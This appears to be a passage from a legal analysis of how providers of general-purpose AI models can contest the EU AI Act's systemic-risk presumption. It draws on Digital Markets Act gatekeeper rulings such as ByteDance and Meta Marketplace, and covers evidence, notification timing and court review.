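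The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and user numbers. The company must have had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years or have a market value of at least €75 billion, and it must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

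TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, well above the user threshold. Its owner, ByteDance, accepted that it met all three sets of thresholds but argued that it was still not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments without opening a market investigation, which is the DMA's procedure for examining them in depth. ByteDance went to court.

In its *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), the General Court of the European Union held that a company must cast doubt on the presumption "with a high degree of plausibility", rejecting ByteDance's argument that it only had to raise doubts. The court inferred this high standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and it may use non-numerical evidence if it relates directly to the presumption.

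ByteDance argued, among other things, that its market value came mainly from its business in China and was a poor measure of its strength in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains that the court faulted the Commission for dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. Though its explanation was plausible, ByteDance lost because it had produced no evidence that cultural or regulatory barriers kept it from using its global wealth in Europe.

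ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Biondi would keep the General Court's standard and thinks a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If they are, the Commission has to open a market investigation. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the court, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

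Verfassungsblog (2024) criticised the General Court's approach for limiting companies' rights of defence, because it reverses the burden of proof and sets a demanding standard of evidence. Schrepel contrasts this approach with ordinary competition law, where the authority has to prove the infringement.

### The services that escaped

The standard is high, but several companies have met it:

| Service | Company | What happened |
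|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Alphabet | Commission accepted the arguments at once, September 2023 |
| Outlook.com | Microsoft | Commission accepted the arguments at once, September 2023 |
| Samsung Internet Browser | Samsung | Commission accepted the arguments at once, September 2023 |
| iMessage | Apple | Escaped after a market investigation, February 2024 |
| Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | Escaped after market investigations, February 2024 |
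| TikTok | ByteDance | Commission rejected the arguments without an investigation |
| Messenger | Meta | Commission rejected the arguments without an investigation |

The Commission explained that Samsung had given "sufficiently justified arguments" for its browser (Library of Congress, 2023). *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) confirms the outcome for the four services the Commission investigated.

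According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek*, the Commission designated 22 services in September 2023 and left four others under investigation. It accepted the companies' arguments for another three at once. Seven of the 29 services avoided designation, including all four that the Commission investigated, so the important step for companies that contested the presumption was persuading the Commission to investigate.

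The Commission could still change its decision on the four services. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes its promise to keep monitoring them "should any substantial changes arise". An acceptance under the AI Act carries a similar condition, but the AI Act guidelines make the provider responsible for reporting the change.

### How far the comparison holds

The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) use much of the same language. Both allow a company to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that, "exceptionally", the presumption should not apply to it. If a provider challenged a decision under the AI Act, EU courts would probably start from the DMA cases.

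According to Schrepel, Biondi's opinion would require companies to submit all their evidence against the presumption with the notification. This is manageable under the DMA, where a company already has years of user figures, but it would be particularly harsh for AI companies. Under the AI Act, it could prevent the company in the example from relying in May on benchmark results that did not exist on 15 March. A court would have good reason to be more flexible when the law requires notification before training.

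The standard of proof may also be lower under the AI Act. The General Court derived its standard from both "exceptionally" and "manifestly", but the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". Biondi called the General Court's use of that word "unfortunate" but kept the standard, which suggests that the standard rests mainly on "manifestly". A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has used non-binding guidelines to add a requirement that the legislators left out.

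The Commission's best reply is that Article 52(3) refers to a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds at least as strict. But under that provision, the Commission rejects arguments when they are insufficiently substantiated and the provider has also failed to demonstrate this. That leaves unclear what should happen to arguments that are well substantiated but fall short of proof.

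The DMA's test also has a different function, which is to determine whether the Commission may reject a company's arguments without investigating them. A company that passes may still lose later. The AI Act has no second stage, and the guidelines appear to mean that a provider succeeds if it manifestly calls the presumption into question.

The DMA's presumption also rests on a closer proxy than the AI Act's. A service with 45 million users is very likely to matter to businesses that want to reach them, whereas compute is a looser guide to capability, which the Commission can test directly. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The EU AI Act* (2026), sees hallmarks of the DMA and the Digital Services Act in the AI Act's approach and thinks that approach may prove misguided in such a fast-changing field.

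The example model is also only 10 percent above the compute threshold, while TikTok had nearly three times as many users as the presumption required. Under the AI Act, the European Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a weak model just above 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance than ByteDance had, even if the courts adopt the DMA's standard unchanged.

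### Comparison with a moving frontier

A provider has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, which gets easier as other companies' models improve. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-6 Astra used about 85 times as much training compute as the example model. In August 2024, when the Act came into force, a model just above 10^25 FLOP was much closer to the largest training runs.

The date of the comparison can affect the result. The guidelines refer to the most advanced models "at the time of notification". If the Commission takes six months to decide and the recent trend continues, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will have risen by about 7 points, so the provider will want the Commission to use the date of its decision instead.

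A June 2026 judgment gives some support to a provider contesting its classification. The General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Meta as a gatekeeper for Facebook Marketplace. According to De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*, the Commission had relied mainly on data from 2020 to 2022, although in July 2023, shortly before the decision, Meta had limited how many items each user could list, which might have removed business sellers from the service. The court held that the Commission should have assessed the service as it was on the day of the decision.

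The judgment does not settle the question for AI models. The court accepted that the DMA's numerical thresholds use data from past years, and objected only to using old data to decide what kind of service Marketplace was. The Commission could argue that the guidelines also set a date for a comparison, but how a model compares with its competitors depends on the models available now. A decision based on the frontier as it stood six months earlier would be hard to defend if using the current one would change the result.

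Once the Commission has rejected a provider's arguments, Article 52 gives the provider no express right to present them again when its model has fallen further behind. A model that was among the best when it was classified could therefore stay in the class long after it has become mediocre, and its provider would still have all the duties.

### Two versions of the example model

Suppose the company in the example underestimated its compute in good faith, finds the true figure in its chip logs in December 2026, and notifies the Commission within two weeks. The model is finished, so the company can attach test results to its notification. The table gives two possible sets of facts.

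| Evidence | Rebuttal should succeed | Rebuttal should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150, about 21 months behind the record | 167, about 6 months behind |
| Best subject | General knowledge, well behind the leaders | Programming, level with the leaders |
| Work without supervision | Fails after a few steps | Completes software tasks that take hours |
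| Tests submitted | A wide range, with and without tools, including a version that does not refuse | A few knowledge tests, without tools |

On the first set of facts, the model is far behind the leaders overall and in every subject tested. The company also tested a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, so nobody can object that safety training hid the model's abilities, and it tested the model with tools, which can make a large difference.

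The Commission could still object that the model might have abilities nobody has found yet. The law firm DLA Piper notes that it can be difficult to show that a model's potential emergent properties "have not, and will not, manifest", and considers the criteria for rebuttal qualitative and discretionary. But if the standard is a high degree of plausibility, the company does not have to rule out every undiscovered ability. A gap of 24 points, supported by a wide range of tests, should be enough.

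On the second set of facts, the company would probably stress that its compute is only 10 percent above the threshold and about 1.2 percent of GPT-6 Astra's. Both statements are true, but they are weak evidence when the model scores only 2 points below GPT-6 Astra in direct tests. Better data and training methods can explain how the model got this strong with so little compute. The company also left out tests of programming and tool use, where its model does best, and the AI Office could easily discover this by running them.

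A model with uneven capabilities would be harder to judge. Suppose it scores 150 overall but matches the leading models at finding security flaws in software. The Act does not specify whether a model has to match the most advanced models in all respects or only in some. The company could argue that its model is plainly not one of the most advanced. The Commission could answer that the definition refers to capabilities, and that offensive hacking is one of the risks the class exists to control. The company's rebuttal would probably fail because the company has the burden of proof.

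### What a rebuttal reveals

A company that contests its classification has to give the Commission much of what it withholds from the public. Every notification includes the compute figure, and the supporting material may also reveal the model's size, training data and how the company trained it.

The guidelines only advise providers to submit the technical details. A provider could leave some out, but the Commission may then find its arguments insufficiently substantiated. The provider also cannot save the details for a later court case. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court held in the ByteDance case that a company may not present evidence against the presumption for the first time in court.

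The effect of this disclosure depends on how capable the model is. If a company used ordinary methods and its model lags behind the leading ones, the technical details support its case and reveal little that a competitor would want. If a company has matched the leading models with little compute, the details are valuable to competitors and also help explain why its model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

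The provider's rebuttal would not necessarily become public. But the provider would have to tell the Commission that its model is well behind its competitors' while promoting it to customers. The Commission could treat an advertisement claiming that the model beats the leading chatbots as evidence against the rebuttal.

### Providers that never notified

A company that never notified the Commission cannot use a notification to argue against the classification. If the Commission designates its model under Article 52(1) because of the missing notification, the company also has no right to the reassessment in Article 52(5), which covers only designations under Article 52(4).

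| Provider's position | Rebuttal under Article 52(2) | Reassessment under Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Notified and presented arguments | Yes | No |
| Notified without arguments | Not after the notification, on a literal reading | No |
| Did not notify, designated under Article 52(1) | No, on a literal reading | No |
| Designated under Article 52(4) | No | Yes, after six months |

A company designated after failing to notify could be worse off than one that had no duty to notify. Suppose the Commission designates two equally capable models on 1 December 2026, one under Article 52(1) because its provider failed to report it, and one under Article 52(4) because it is equivalent to the leading models. The provider designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment from 1 June 2027, but the provider designated under Article 52(1) cannot, even if its model has fallen just as far behind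 by then.

The right to reassessment is also limited. The provider needs objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. Progress by competitors should qualify as such a reason, but the European Commission also has to consider the other criteria in Annex XIII, and the model may have gained many users in the meantime. The Commission must take the request into account but only "may decide to reassess". If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

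Stricter treatment of companies that did not notify the Commission makes some sense. If they had the same options as companies that did, a company could stay silent and present its arguments only if the Commission noticed. But a permanent classification would be a heavy penalty for late notification, on top of a possible fine, and would have little to do with the risk the model poses.

The company gets a hearing before any designation, where it could argue that its compute was below the threshold or that the model is too weak to be "presenting systemic risks", the condition Article 52(1) sets for designation. The Commission would have difficulty refusing to hear arguments about a condition its own decision has to meet. It also "may" designate the model but does not have to, so it could fine the company for failing to notify without designating an outdated model.

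A company that discovers its mistake before the Commission does should notify the Commission at once. Article 52(2) requires any arguments to come with the notification, but does not expressly exclude a late notification. The company in the previous example could therefore attach its test results even if the Commission considers the notification months late.

This also affects a company that is unsure whether its model passed 10^25 FLOP. If it doesn't notify the Commission, it can still dispute the compute figure later but may lose its right to rebuttal. If it notifies as a precaution, it can present its evidence on capability, but it takes on the systemic-risk duties until the Commission decides. The Act does not provide for a conditional notification, but nothing in Article 52 prevents a company from saying in its notification that it is unsure of the true figure.

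### Going to court

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, normally within two months. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The provider can challenge a designation and, very probably, a decision rejecting its rebuttal. Such a rejection denies the provider an exemption that would have ended its duties, although the Commission might argue that it only confirms a status the model already had by law.

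A provider that notified without presenting arguments has no Commission decision to challenge. Its model is in the class by operation of law, so the provider would have to wait for a later decision, such as a fine, and dispute the classification then. If the Commission never answers a rebuttal, the provider can formally call on it to act, and can sue for failure to act if the Commission has not taken a position within two months.

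The court checks whether the Commission applied the right legal test, relied on sound evidence, respected the provider's rights and explained its decision. It does not decide afresh whether the model is among the most advanced. The Marketplace case shows how a provider can win on the last of these grounds, the explanation. According to SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026), the Commission had offered no concrete analysis of Meta's changes, so neither Meta nor the court could tell why the Commission still thought the service qualified. If the Commission rejected a rebuttal without explaining which models it used for comparison, or how close to them a model has to be, its decision would have a similar weakness.

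A mistake by the Commission does not always lead to annulment. ByteDance complained that the Commission had not told it in advance about one of its findings, that the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services. The General Court agreed but upheld the decision because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient. If a final decision cites a benchmark that the Commission had not raised with the provider, the provider would likewise have to show that the remaining reasons are insufficient.

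Going to court also takes a long time, and a provider's model may no longer be on sale by the time the provider wins. The Commission designated ByteDance on 5 September 2023, and the General Court ruled about ten months later, in July 2024, under an expedited procedure. The court took almost 33 months to decide Meta's case, which concerned a designation made on the same day. On the recent trend, the frontier would advance by about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in ten months and 38 points in 33 months.

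Suing does not suspend the decision. A provider can ask the court for interim measures, but the court refused ByteDance's request, so ByteDance's duties remained in place. An AI model provider would normally have to show that the decision was likely to cause it serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The cost of testing a model and reporting incidents would rarely meet that standard, although a forced disclosure of trade secrets might.

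Competitors may also go to court if the Commission accepts a rebuttal. Opera, which makes a rival browser, has challenged the decision not to designate Microsoft's services under the DMA, as Wolters Kluwer notes. An AI company's competitor would first have to learn of the acceptance, which Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish. The competitor would also have to show that the decision affected it directly and individually, which is difficult for a company that merely sells a competing chatbot.
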